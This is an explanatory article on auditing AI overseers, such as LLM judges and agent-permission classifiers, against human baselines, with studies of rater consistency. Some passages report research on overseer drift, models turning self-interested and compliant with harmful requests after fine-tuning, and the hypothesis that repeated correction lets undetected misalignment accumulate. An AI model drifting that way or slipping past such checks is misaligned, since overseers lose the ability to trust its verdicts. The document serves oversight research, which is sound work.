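# Using label distributions instead of single verdicts as audit baselines

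## What is an audit against earlier human judgments, and why is one stored verdict a weak baseline?

An AI overseer is a model that grades or approves the outputs or actions of other AI systems. Research papers usually call it an LLM judge, since it is a large language model (LLM). Companies use overseers when there is more material than people can review. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of overseers at Netflix that check the short texts telling members why the service recommended a title. In a five-week trial, the overseers checked hundreds of thousands of these texts a week, passed the acceptable ones and sent the others back with a reason.

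Other overseers grant or withhold permission. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, must ask before acting outside a restricted area of the user's computer. OpenAI's documentation describes a setting that sends the request to a second agent instead of a person. The second agent decides whether the action should run and gives its reasons. If it refuses, the coding agent must find a safer route or stop and ask the user. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, now works similarly by default, with a classifier that evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026).

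Since this kind of overseer replaces a person, the obvious check is to compare its verdicts with a person's. OpenAI did this on a sample of internal coding sessions from March 2026, measuring how often the reviewing agent accepted requests that users had approved. A sample of approved requests can show that an overseer is too strict but can hardly show that it is too lax. OpenAI tested safety separately on partly synthetic data.

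In an audit against earlier human judgments, the auditor keeps a set of human judgments as a baseline and periodically compares the overseer's latest verdicts with it.

### Why an overseer's standards may shift

The first reason is that the model changes. Most overseers run on a provider's servers, and Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that a new version can alter the scoring without any announcement. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers also update models under unchanged names.

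Several experiments from 2026 measured the effect by replacing only the judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 2,377 student essays. These models included five pairs of an older and a newer model, and in every pair the newer one was measurably harsher or milder, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did the same with machine-learning research proposals and three pairs of open-weight models. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The direction of the change was uncertain for the third pair, from Google's Gemma family.

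So an auditor cannot assume that a newer overseer will be stricter or better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared each judge with the next size up in the Qwen3 family or the next release in the MiniMax family. They found a robust gain in accuracy at only one step, from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 4-billion-parameter one.

Changing the instructions can have the same effect even if the model stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 choose the better of two fixed answers to each of 500 prompts, then repeat the task with an instruction to put accuracy first. The outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 26.9% of the prompts. These changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by just half a point out of 100, and an auditor who tracked only the average would have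 missed them.

Most of that 26.9% was noise, however. When Yorke reran the original instructions unchanged, 21.2% of outcomes changed. After subtracting the average rerun rate of the two sets of instructions, she found an excess of 6.7 percentage points for the new criteria. The amount of noise depends on the model and the task. In a pilot experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 50 items ten times, and its verdict on an item differed between runs 6.4% of the time on average. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 80% of the items.

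Further training is a third cause. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, neither of which is related to medicine. One of the models reasons before it answers, and its answers showed almost no shift until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the shift grew steadily as the harmful share increased. The kind of training matters too. In *Value Drifts* (2025), training on example answers largely set the values a model expressed, and later training on people's preferences between answers changed them little. Neither experiment trained an overseer, though an overseer is usually the same sort of model with instructions to judge.

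In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an AI system that begins aligned, meaning that it behaves as its specification requires, will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if the developers select each time for alignment according to "fixed and unreliable metrics". They compare this to a familiar problem in training, where an LLM that trains for long enough against a fixed reward model learns to exploit its flaws, so developers limit the number of steps. Repeated correction against a fixed alignment test might similarly remove the misalignment that the test can detect while the rest accumulates.

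They also give the main objection. Misalignment that escapes detection is a very specific state, so random changes should not lead there unless there are far more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned, and nobody has tested whether there are. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of selection rounds, because selection also removed the agents that drifted fastest. Misalignment built up faster when the simulation started with fewer slow-drifting agents. Clymer and colleagues call the empirical evidence mixed and think the hypothesis is probably false for current LLM agents. The hypothesis still matters for audits because a stored baseline is a fixed metric, and its reliability depends on what the auditor stored.

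Drift is a systematic change over time in how an overseer, or a group of people, judges the same items. The variation Yorke saw between identical runs is not systematic, so it doesn't count as drift. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge drift" for a different problem, in which an unchanged judge comes to agree less with people because the cases reaching it have changed. An overseer could drift in that sense without changing its verdict on any old case.

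### The audit step by step

The auditor first chooses the items. An item is one case with the information a judge needs to decide it. For an overseer that permits or refuses actions, this is the action an agent proposes and the circumstances. The items stay the same throughout the audit, so that changes in the verdicts cannot come from changes in the cases. Ordinary traffic may contain too few items that deserve a refusal. For example, failures were rare among Netflix's texts, and Kong and colleagues built their starting benchmark of roughly 900 texts with nearly equal numbers of passes and failures.

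Next, qualified people judge the items under the rules that the overseer is supposed to apply. They should not see the overseer's answers first, because a reviewer who knows the machine's label may anchor on it. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which the first human review is blind for this reason.

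The auditor then stores the results, usually as a single verdict per item, which comes from one person or a majority vote. The auditor could instead store a label distribution, the share of qualified people who give each possible answer, estimated from several judgments. Suppose that 19 in 20 people would permit one action and 12 in 20 would permit another. A majority vote of all of them records both as "permit", so later readers of the record can't tell the two apart. In either form, the record should include the date and the version of the rules, since Luo and Gao found that even labels settled by experts needed revision.

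The overseer now judges every item for the first time, and its verdicts form the snapshot. The auditor records the exact model version, the instructions and, because of Kaplan's result, the reasoning setting. It is worth running the overseer a second time straight away, which Kaplan calls a null test. The model has not changed between the two runs, so any difference between them is noise.

After an update, or at regular intervals, the current overseer judges the same items again (known in drift monitoring as an anchor set). The auditor compares the new verdicts with the snapshot to see how many have changed, and with the baseline to see whether the overseer has moved towards or away from the people who made the baseline.

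The snapshot alone would not be enough, because an overseer can be consistent and still wrong. Luo and Gao's panel of judges, which assesses customer-service chatbots, had been in production for over a year, and every component's own metrics looked acceptable, when the team first compared the whole panel with independent auditors. They used the net detection rate, the share of real failures that a judge flags minus the share of sound conversations that it flags. A judge that guesses scores zero. For failures that were the chatbot's own fault, the panel scored −0.022. After repeated audits and revisions, it reached 0.550.

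### Two kinds of human instability

A single stored verdict is a weak baseline because people differ from one another, and the same person may answer the same item differently on another day. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes inter-rater reliability, which is agreement between people, from test–retest reliability, which is one person's consistency over time. Researchers routinely check the first but almost never the second. One annotator interviewed for the paper, asked about checking over one's own work, replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done." The paper also cites a 2025 count by Abercrombie and colleagues, which found test–retest figures in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-technology research.

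A split vote can arise because people disagree with each other or because each person answers inconsistently, and the vote alone doesn't show which. If 60% of answers to an item are "permit", it may be that six people in ten always permit and the other four always refuse, so asking the same person again never changes the answer. It may also be that every person permits six times in ten, in which case someone asked again will contradict their earlier answer 48% of the time. How often people contradict themselves varies a good deal by task.

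A contested item is one that split the first group of human judges, while a clear item is one on which nearly all qualified judges would agree. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, insists on separating honest variation from mistakes such as lapses of attention, and cites a study of language inference that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Judges also split for different reasons. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder. If the rules do not cover deletion, Harvey and colleagues call the problem ambiguity, and better rules would help. If the item does not show whose files are in the folder, they call it impossibility, and the remedy is to change the item. A split may also come from people's values, plain error, or asking the wrong people. Harvey and colleagues stress that even a unanimous verdict can be wrong, since people can share a misreading of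 the rules.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that an audit has 1,000 permit-or-refuse items. On each of the 800 clear items, 95% of qualified people give the same answer, compared with 60% on each of the 200 contested items. Half the items in each group lean towards permit and half towards refuse.

The auditor asks one randomly chosen person about each item and stores the answer. A second random person then judges every item. The two disagree when one gives the majority answer and the other gives the minority answer. On a clear item this happens with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which makes 76 contradictions over 800 items. On a contested item the probability is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, which makes 96 more. The second person therefore contradicts the baseline on about 172 items even though nothing has drifted.

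If an overseer replaces the second person and always gives the answer most people would give, it contradicts the baseline whenever the stored verdict is a minority one. That happens on 5% of the clear items and 40% of the contested ones, or about 120 items in all.

| Items | Number | Share giving the majority answer | Contradictions by a second person | Contradictions by a majority-answer overseer |
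|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 95% | 76 | 40 |
| Contested | 200 | 60% | 96 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | – | 172 | 120 |

Kleinkop and colleagues advise comparing a judge's agreement with people to the people's agreement with each other. By that standard this overseer does well, so the 120 should not be read as a 12% error rate. Its lead over the second person (120 against 172) comes from never giving a minority answer, not from better judgment.

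A majority vote is a better single verdict than one person's opinion. If five people vote on each item, the same overseer contradicts the stored majority on about 64 items, nearly all of them contested. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar effect in real data, where LLMs generally agreed more closely with the majority label of three human coders than with the individual coders. Using the majority label raised Krippendorff's α, an agreement measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, by 0.08 on average. But the stored majority omits the margin of the vote, so the auditor cannot tell which of the 64 contradictions are on items where people were nearly evenly split.

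Single verdicts also make real drift hard to see. If the baseline has one stored opinion per item, an overseer that becomes more lenient might switch from refuse to permit on 50 of the contested items where most people would refuse. About 30 of the 50 stored verdicts are "refuse" and 20 are "permit", so the overseer contradicts 20 before the switch and 30 after it, and total contradictions rise only from 120 to 130. In roughly one baseline out of ten, the total would not rise at all because of who happened to supply the verdicts. The same switch on 50 clear items would add about 45 contradictions. Comparing the overseer with the snapshot would reveal all 50 changes in either case, provided the overseer is otherwise consistent, but on the contested items the stored verdicts are weak evidence of whether people would object.

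Trying to remove the contradictions can do harm. An engineer who adjusted the overseer until it matched every stored verdict would teach it 120 minority answers, 40 of them on items where 95% of people think the opposite. Doing that after every audit comes close to the situation Clymer and colleagues describe, with repeated modification under a fixed and unreliable metric.

### Three ways to handle an unstable baseline

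An auditor can store the label distribution for each item and compare the overseer's verdicts with the full spread of human answers. A second option is to scale any drift in the overseer's verdicts by how much the original judges disagreed. A third is to monitor only the items on which those judges agreed.

Each of these options has precedents in existing work. Plank surveys how researchers handle annotator disagreement in training and test data. Some keep every annotator's label, while others filter out items with low agreement, which she objects wastes data. Kong and colleagues come close to the second option. At least three people rate each text in Netflix's weekly sample, and an alarm goes off if the overseer scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater, so the tolerance widens when the raters differ more. However, they still use the majority label, a single verdict,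 as their reference. Kaplan took the third option when writing his test questions, including only those with an aligned answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tried all three on the same AI overseer. The case for any of them rests on arithmetic like that above and on separate studies of human consistency, sample sizes and model drift.

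## How much do people's verdicts change when they judge the same items again?

People contradict themselves on a second judgment anywhere from almost never to more than half the time, depending on the task and the item. In the largest study described here, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to make a hard moral choice about which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices, and people could complete up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

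### Choosing who gets a kidney

Six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients between left and right each time to make the scenarios harder to recognize. They also fixed the difficulty in advance. In the two easiest scenarios, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. In the two hardest, four features favored each patient.

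Response stability measures consistency as the share of a person's answers to a scenario that match their most frequent answer. The remainder, instability, averaged between 6% and 20% depending on the scenario and was clearly higher in the four scenarios with more trade-offs.

These percentages understate how often an auditor who stores one answer and asks again later will get a different one. A person who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has an instability of 20%, but two of those ten answers, drawn at random, differ 36% of the time.

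Several of the same researchers had run two smaller experiments first. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make similar choices in ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for the first experiment and 82 for the second, and analyzed the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions. Again six scenarios recurred. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three of them and expected the other three to split people. In the second experiment both expectations held:

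| Scenario | Answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability | Chance that two people's answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 2% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 1% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 1% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 47% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 50% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 40% |

The last column is calculated from the first and helps show whether a split vote comes from people disagreeing with each other or from individuals changing their answers. In the closest scenario, where 53% of answers favored one patient, two people's answers differ half the time. A stability of 86% means that two answers from the same person differ about a quarter of the time at most. So most of the split came from people with different views, though many of them also wavered. Only five of the 52 people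 never changed an answer on any of the six controversial scenarios, and some split their answers almost evenly.

People probably change their answers because the choice is a close call for them. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature and used the weights to score the two patients. On the controversial scenarios, the closer the two scores, the less stable that person's answers (a rank correlation of 0.54 between the gap and the stability). Keswani and colleagues found the same link with weights estimated only from the scenarios that did not recur, which is a cleaner test. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, because on the controversial scenarios people took longer when they went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on average in the closest scenario. The amount of information does not seem to explain them either,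 because people were 99% stable on an uncontroversial scenario whose patients differed on five features, as many as in each controversial scenario.

Someone with fixed priorities who applies them a little randomly would change their answer mostly on close calls. So the paper's conclusion that the instability is more than random noise, because it varies with difficulty, doesn't quite follow.

### Changes in how a person decides

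A handful of repeated items can't show whether people have changed their priorities, so Keswani and colleagues added a second measure, model stability. For each person and session, they fitted a logistic regression to all 60 answers to predict the person's choices from the patients' features. They then used each person's models from two sessions to predict the choice for 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated how often the predictions matched, corrected for chance. The predictions matched slightly less often as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

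The two measures had a correlation of 0.65, but they differed for some people. When the researchers split people at the median of each measure, 49 of the 404 had stable answers on the repeated scenarios but unstable models, and 55 had the reverse. An auditor who repeats a few old items could therefore miss a change in people's priorities, or mistake inconsistent answers on close calls for such a change.

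People with stable answers tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have settled on a view, or they may have been tired and taking a shortcut, and it is impossible to tell which from their choices alone. People who were unstable on both measures kept changing the weight they gave to each feature. Their answers were also harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher in this group than among people who were stable on both measures. In three of four tests, the error also grew with the number of questions since training. A stored baseline could go out of date in the same way.

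Part of the apparent change in priorities is estimation error, because each model is fitted to only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating respondents who followed a fixed rule. In their second experiment, models fitted to different sessions of one simulated respondent agreed on 88.6% of all possible choices. For real people the figure was 79.6%, which leaves about nine points of disagreement attributable to changes in the person. Models of two different people agreed on 73.4%, only about six points less than models of the same person on two days. The true gap is probably wider, because the comparison between people used models fitted to all their sessions, which are less noisy.

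### Other tasks

Overseers usually apply written rules, and people are more consistent when the rules determine the answer. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports on one expert who marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents full of stock phrases. When the same wording came up again weeks or months later, the expert chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and always attached the word to the same place in the sentence. The paper treats these figures as an upper limit, because repetitive text is the easiest to mark consistently.

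People can also be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, but the correlations between different annotators' ratings were only 0.45 to 0.69.

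Overlapping categories are harder to label consistently. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026), 25 people looked for 20 persuasion techniques in dialogues. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks on about 175 others, and then labeled the first 30 again from scratch. On average, they kept 65% of their original labels for a technique. They kept about 75% for flattery, which has clear signs in the text, but only 41% for a vaguer technique called "liking". The experts (psychologists and communication specialists) were more consistent than the teachers, parents and adolescents, with a Krippendorff's α between first and second labels of 0.51, compared with 0.39.

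Some of those changes may be improvements. The annotators attended a question-and-answer session after the first round, and they often replaced a broad label with a more specific one. A language model that saw 30 examples from the second round was slightly better at predicting the labels on dialogues annotated between the two rounds than one that saw first-round examples. But the same people labeled those dialogues after the session, so a lasting change in their labeling habits would produce the same result even if their labels were no more accurate.

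The least consistent judgments come from a single scholar. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), Shvets divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". Shvets did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Cohen's κ, on which 0 again means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where segments began. For the functions it was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though Shvets had invented the categories. In two of the myths, a function often moved one passage earlier or later between readings. The scheme names the functions but doesn't define them, so the task is closer to judging without written rules than to applying a policy. Three families of LLMs scored 0.50 to 0.85 on the same labels, but their runs were almost simultaneous, so it is unfair to compare them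 with a person's readings months apart.

Such figures are rare because few annotation projects ask anyone to judge the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should measure each annotator's consistency as well as agreement between annotators, partly because this helps distinguish real differences of view from random error.

### Is the group steadier than its members?

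In a large group, many individual changes of verdict cancel out. Suppose 100 people judge a contested item, and each gives their less usual answer 14% of the time, about the rate in the controversial kidney scenarios. If an auditor asks them all twice, about 24 will change their answer. But roughly as many will switch in one direction as in the other, so the share who say "permit" will typically move by only about 5 percentage points. With a panel of five, the share will typically move by about 22 points.

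Repeated data collections mostly show the same pattern. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) analyzed nine datasets, each labeled by crowds of online workers at least three times. In five of them, workers watched short news videos and marked which people, places, events or other concepts were relevant. Fifteen workers judged each video in each of three rounds, at least three months apart. They agreed poorly with one another (α between 0.25 and 0.44), but the share who marked a concept as relevant was similar from round to round, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.91.

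For two other datasets, one of product reviews and one of tweets about disasters, new workers judged the same items in each of five weekly rounds. The majority answers did not differ significantly between rounds, but this is a weak test because each dataset had only 20 items.

The high rank correlations show that the concepts stayed in much the same order, but they cannot show an auditor whether workers became more lenient overall. If workers in a later round had marked every concept as relevant ten percentage points more often, the order would have stayed the same, and so would the correlation.

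Averaging also can't remove a change that many people share. In the persuasion study by Markiewicz and colleagues, the total number of labels barely changed between rounds, from 1,821 to 1,816, but the count for one technique rose by 46% and the count for "liking" fell by 25%, because many people's labels changed in the same direction. An auditor who looked only at the total would have thought the group's verdicts were stable.

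Inel and colleagues describe a case in which one group rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words around 2001, and two other groups rated the same pairs almost 20 years later. The first group's average ratings correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with those of the later groups, so the relative ratings of most pairs changed little, but a few changed dramatically. "Arafat" and "peace" had a much higher rating in the first round, as did "Maradona" and "football". The later raters also came from a different recruitment platform, but the passage of time is a plausible cause of the changes in these pairs.

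Who judges the items can matter as much as when they judge them. In the dataset on facial expressions, workers in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest and an international group judged the same videos, and the groups' scores for each emotion were mostly weakly correlated. Some of the difference is noise, because only two workers judged each video in a round, but Inel and colleagues attribute much of it to the workers' backgrounds. An auditor who replaces the original judges with people from elsewhere could therefore see a shift unrelated to time.

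### Does early disagreement predict later change?

Two of the three options for handling an unstable baseline, scaling drift by the original disagreement and leaving out contested items, make more sense if early disagreement on an item predicts that its verdicts will later change.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three annotators rate 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of the annotators rated 250 of the texts again. The researchers chose 220 of these because one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The other 30 were controls with little or moderate disagreement. The more the annotators had disagreed at first, the more their scores changed the second time. On the texts with almost no initial disagreement, nearly all the changes were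 within 25 points.

However, choosing items for their extreme disagreement would produce this pattern even if all the texts were equally difficult, because extreme results are partly luck and tend to be followed by less extreme ones (regression to the mean). Suppose 90% of people would permit each of 1,000 actions, and a separate panel of five judges each one. By chance, about 81 panels will include two or more people who refuse. The actions they judged look contested, with an average of 2.1 refusals out of five, but when new panels judge them, the average falls to 0.5, the same as for any other action. For actions that the first panel unanimously permitted, the average rises only from zero to 0.5. Initial disagreement is therefore associated with later change, even though the actions are equally difficult and nobody has changed their mind.

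The Estonian data are strong evidence of this effect. The scores of the two annotators who returned had a correlation of 0.63 across all 1,000 texts. On the selected texts, the correlation was below 0.25 in the first round because the researchers had picked texts with large disagreements. When the annotators rescored those texts in the second round, it was 0.68, about the normal level.

Some of the difficulty may still be real. A fourth annotator later rated the whole dataset, and her scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.68 with those of the first three. On the selected texts, her scores correlated at only about 0.41 with the second-round scores. Her ratings weren't used to select the texts, so this gap is harder to attribute to chance. But the gap is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.68 between the two returning annotators, and the study had too few annotators to settle the matter.

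The kidney studies are better evidence because the researchers decided which scenarios would be difficult before collecting the main data. Keswani and colleagues also tested 17 candidate scenarios on 67 other people and chose six on which the level of agreement varied widely. In the main study, people agreed with each other much less on the scenarios where their own answers were less stable. On these items, disagreement between people predicts that individuals will change their answers, and this cannot be explained by selecting scenarios on a chance first result.

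For clear items, the link between agreement and stability is partly arithmetic, because Boerstler and colleagues calculated agreement from the answers in all sessions, not just the first. If 99% of all answers to a scenario favor the same patient, hardly anyone can have changed their answer. On contested items, a group could split evenly with everyone keeping the same view, so the informative finding is that answers to the controversial scenarios were 12 to 14% unstable.

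The size of the split is a weaker guide to how stable people's verdicts are. In the second experiment, stability differed by only 1.5 percentage points between the scenario with a 53% majority and the one with a 72% majority. The first experiment suggests a stronger relationship. Two scenarios that were meant to be controversial drew more than 75% agreement, and people were 94 to 95% stable on them, compared with 90% on the one that did split the group. The three kidney experiments include only 18 repeated scenarios in total, too few for an auditor to estimate how much instability increases with disagreement.

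The myths may be a counterexample. Shvets found that the label changes were not concentrated in a few difficult passages. All three readings differed in fewer places than they would have if the same number of changes had fallen at random. With one reader, disagreement between people can't be used as a predictor, but if changes are spread throughout the material, no filter for difficult items could remove most of them. The test would miss a difficult passage on which two readings moved to the same new label.

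These findings concern individuals who change their answers. The news videos suggest that the group's distribution is not necessarily more likely to move on contested items. Workers disagreed a great deal about which concepts were relevant, but the share who chose each one stayed much the same for months. Early disagreement is a useful warning that one person's stored verdict might change next time, but it is weak evidence that a well-estimated distribution will go out of date as an audit baseline.

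A direct test of whether judgments of contested items change more would need three rounds. The first would sort items by disagreement, and the second and third would be compared to measure the change. Because the first round would not be used to measure the change, regression to the mean could not create the result. None of the studies here did this for group distributions.

### What short intervals cannot show

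The kidney studies have the most participants but cover very short periods. People who completed all five sessions of the later study took about eight days on average, and the earlier experiments lasted two weeks. That is long enough to detect wavering, fatigue or practice effects, but too short to show how people's standards change over months or years as they gain experience or as events alter what seems acceptable. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods but did not test for them, and it would be unsafe to extrapolate a correlation of −0.12 from a few days to a year.

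Short gaps between judgments can also bias the result in either direction. People who remember an earlier answer may repeat it and appear more stable than they are. They may also learn from the repetition or get bored, which changes their answers for reasons that would not arise in an ordinary review. The Estonian annotators recognized some texts after four months but said they could not remember their scores. One also said that after several subjective texts in a row, they began to look for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. An auditor who presents old items in a new order could trigger the same effect.

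When people are retested only after a long gap, their changed verdicts combine momentary wavering with any lasting change of mind. The two Estonian rounds were four months apart and the readings of the myths up to ten months apart, but nobody in either study also judged the items again after a day or two. Shvets proposes a retest after a short interval for this reason. An auditor could do the same with human judges, much as an immediate second run of an overseer measures its noise. If people contradict themselves on 12% of items after two days and 15% after a year, only the extra three points suggest a slower change. They don't show whether that change is a legitimate revision of the standard.

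Comparisons between different people at different times are even harder to interpret. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined tweets that several annotators had labeled for sentiment. Agreement was almost perfect (κ = 0.98) when the labels for a tweet came within a minute of each other, but κ was 0.33 lower when they came more than a day apart. A shift in standards within days could explain this drop, but so could tiredness or distraction, because the widely spaced labels came mostly from the later batches, when academic pressure led the annotators to spread their work over more days.

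Harvey and colleagues note that there is no agreed interval for a retest. The right interval depends on how long the auditor plans to keep the baseline. A baseline meant to last two years needs evidence from people who judged the same items again after about two years. The kidney studies can't provide that evidence, and neither can one or two annotators who returned after a few months.

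## What should be stored for each item, and how many judgments does it take?

Each item's record should keep every individual answer rather than only a summary, along with who gave it, when, and under which rules. An auditor needs these details to check later whether people have changed their minds. One or two answers per item are enough to estimate an average over many items. Estimating how people split on one particular item takes about 20 answers for a rough idea and about 100 for an estimate that is usually within five percentage points.

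### A useful record

Take the earlier example of an agent that asks to delete a folder. Part of the record for that item might look like this:

| Rater | Date | Rules | Answer | Would also accept | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R07 | 3 March | Version 2 | Permit | – | The agent made this folder earlier |
| R11 | 3 March | Version 2 | Refuse | Permit | The rules don't mention deletion |
| R15 | 4 March | Version 2 | Refuse | – | It may hold the user's own files |
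| R07 | 17 March | Version 2 | Permit | Refuse | The agent probably made this folder |

The codes stand in for names, and each person keeps the same code on every item. R07 appears twice because the auditor asked for a second judgment two weeks later, without showing R07 the first one. R07 gave the same answer but was less sure of it.

The record also needs the full instructions and the list of available answers, because a change to either can change the results. If a later round adds the option "ask the user", some people who would have refused will choose it instead, so refusals will fall even though nobody has become more lenient.

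Reasons help the auditor tell why people disagreed. R11 has found a gap in the rules, while R15 has noticed that the item does not show whose files are in the folder. Reasons can also expose mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second follows from the first, and explained their labels. Two months later, the annotators reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, without knowing who had written them, and marked which ones made sense. In the paper's model, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own. A label that its author rejects on review is more likely to be a mistake than a considered minority view.

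### What percentages leave out

Many comparisons use only the percentage of people who gave each answer, but storing only that percentage loses the record of who gave which answer. Suppose five people judge 100 items, and on every item four of them permit and one refuses. The stored figure is 80% "permit" for each item, whether one very strict person refused all 100 times or each of the five refused on a different set of 20 items.

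If the strict person is replaced by someone like the other four, the share of "permit" answers will rise from 80% to 100% on every item. An auditor with only the percentages would see a large shift towards leniency. With the individual answers and codes, the auditor could see that the four remaining people had not changed their answers. In the other case, replacing any one of the five with a similar person should make little difference to the overall share.

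A percentage also omits the number of answers behind it, so 60% of five people looks the same as 60% of a hundred. An auditor who has only the percentage cannot remove a careless rater afterwards or recalculate the result for experts only. If the result is 60% in two rounds, the auditor also cannot tell whether it consists of the same people both times, because the percentage does not link each person's answers across rounds.

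### When a person would accept either answer

A complete list of answers can still mislead if people had to choose just one. R11 refused but would have accepted the opposite, and without the "would also accept" column, R11 would look as firmly opposed as R15. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study tasks where the criteria allow more than one valid reading, so one person may consider several ratings correct. They propose asking each person for a response set, which is every answer the person finds reasonable.

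Their model separates three influences on a recorded answer. The first is interpretation, since people who read the rules differently have different response sets. The second is error, such as misreading the item. The third is the forced choice, which makes anyone whose response set contains several answers pick one, by habit or at random.

If there are two possible answers and nobody makes errors, the share who answer "permit" is the share who accept only that answer, plus some fraction of those who accept both. Suppose 40% accept only "permit", 20% accept only "refuse", and 40% accept both and choose either answer equally often. Then 40% + ½ × 40% = 60% will answer "permit". A second population, in which 60% accept only "permit" and 40% accept only "refuse", would also answer "permit" 60% of the time. But if an overseer permits the action, 20% of the first population will object, compared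 with 40% of the second. We can't distinguish the two populations by collecting more answers of the same kind, because both split 60–40.

Errors have the most effect on clear items. If 5% of answers are slips to the opposite option, a 60–40 split becomes 59–41, which is barely noticeable, but a unanimous item becomes 95–5 and appears to have a small dissenting minority.

Forced choices also affect which overseer looks best, because a model scores higher when it breaks ties the way people do. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent. For each measure of agreement with people, they took the highest-scoring judge and tested how well it filtered out unwanted content and estimated how common a property is. Judges selected by standard forced-choice comparisons performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

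That figure is the largest gap, not a typical one, and it depends partly on hypothetical data. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often someone who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. They could ask the LLMs both kinds of question directly, and the models differed widely in how they broke ties.

Auditors have another reason to collect response sets. If an update changes how an overseer breaks ties but not which answers it treats as acceptable, its verdicts will change on many items where either answer is reasonable. A baseline of single answers will make this change look like a departure from human judgment. The change may still matter, for example if the overseer now interrupts users more often, but few people would call the new verdicts wrong.

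Selecting every acceptable answer (the response set) takes raters more effort than choosing one. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking for both on a small part of the dataset and using those items to estimate how single answers relate to response sets. In their experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete information. They also advise removing ambiguity in advance where possible, either with instructions for resolving ties or with a clearly defined "maybe" option.

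### How far off a small panel can be

Even if every rater has a single firm view, a few answers give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would split. The standard error measures how far a panel's result typically falls from the true share. For a true share p and n independent answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 60% of qualified people would permit an action, the standard error is 0.22 with five answers, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

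With a standard error of 0.22, a panel of five is a poor guide to a single item. On this item, 32% of such panels would have a majority for refusing, and 9% would be unanimous one way or the other. The formula assumes that the panel is a random sample of qualified people who answer separately. Five colleagues who discuss the item before answering give the auditor less information than five who answer separately.

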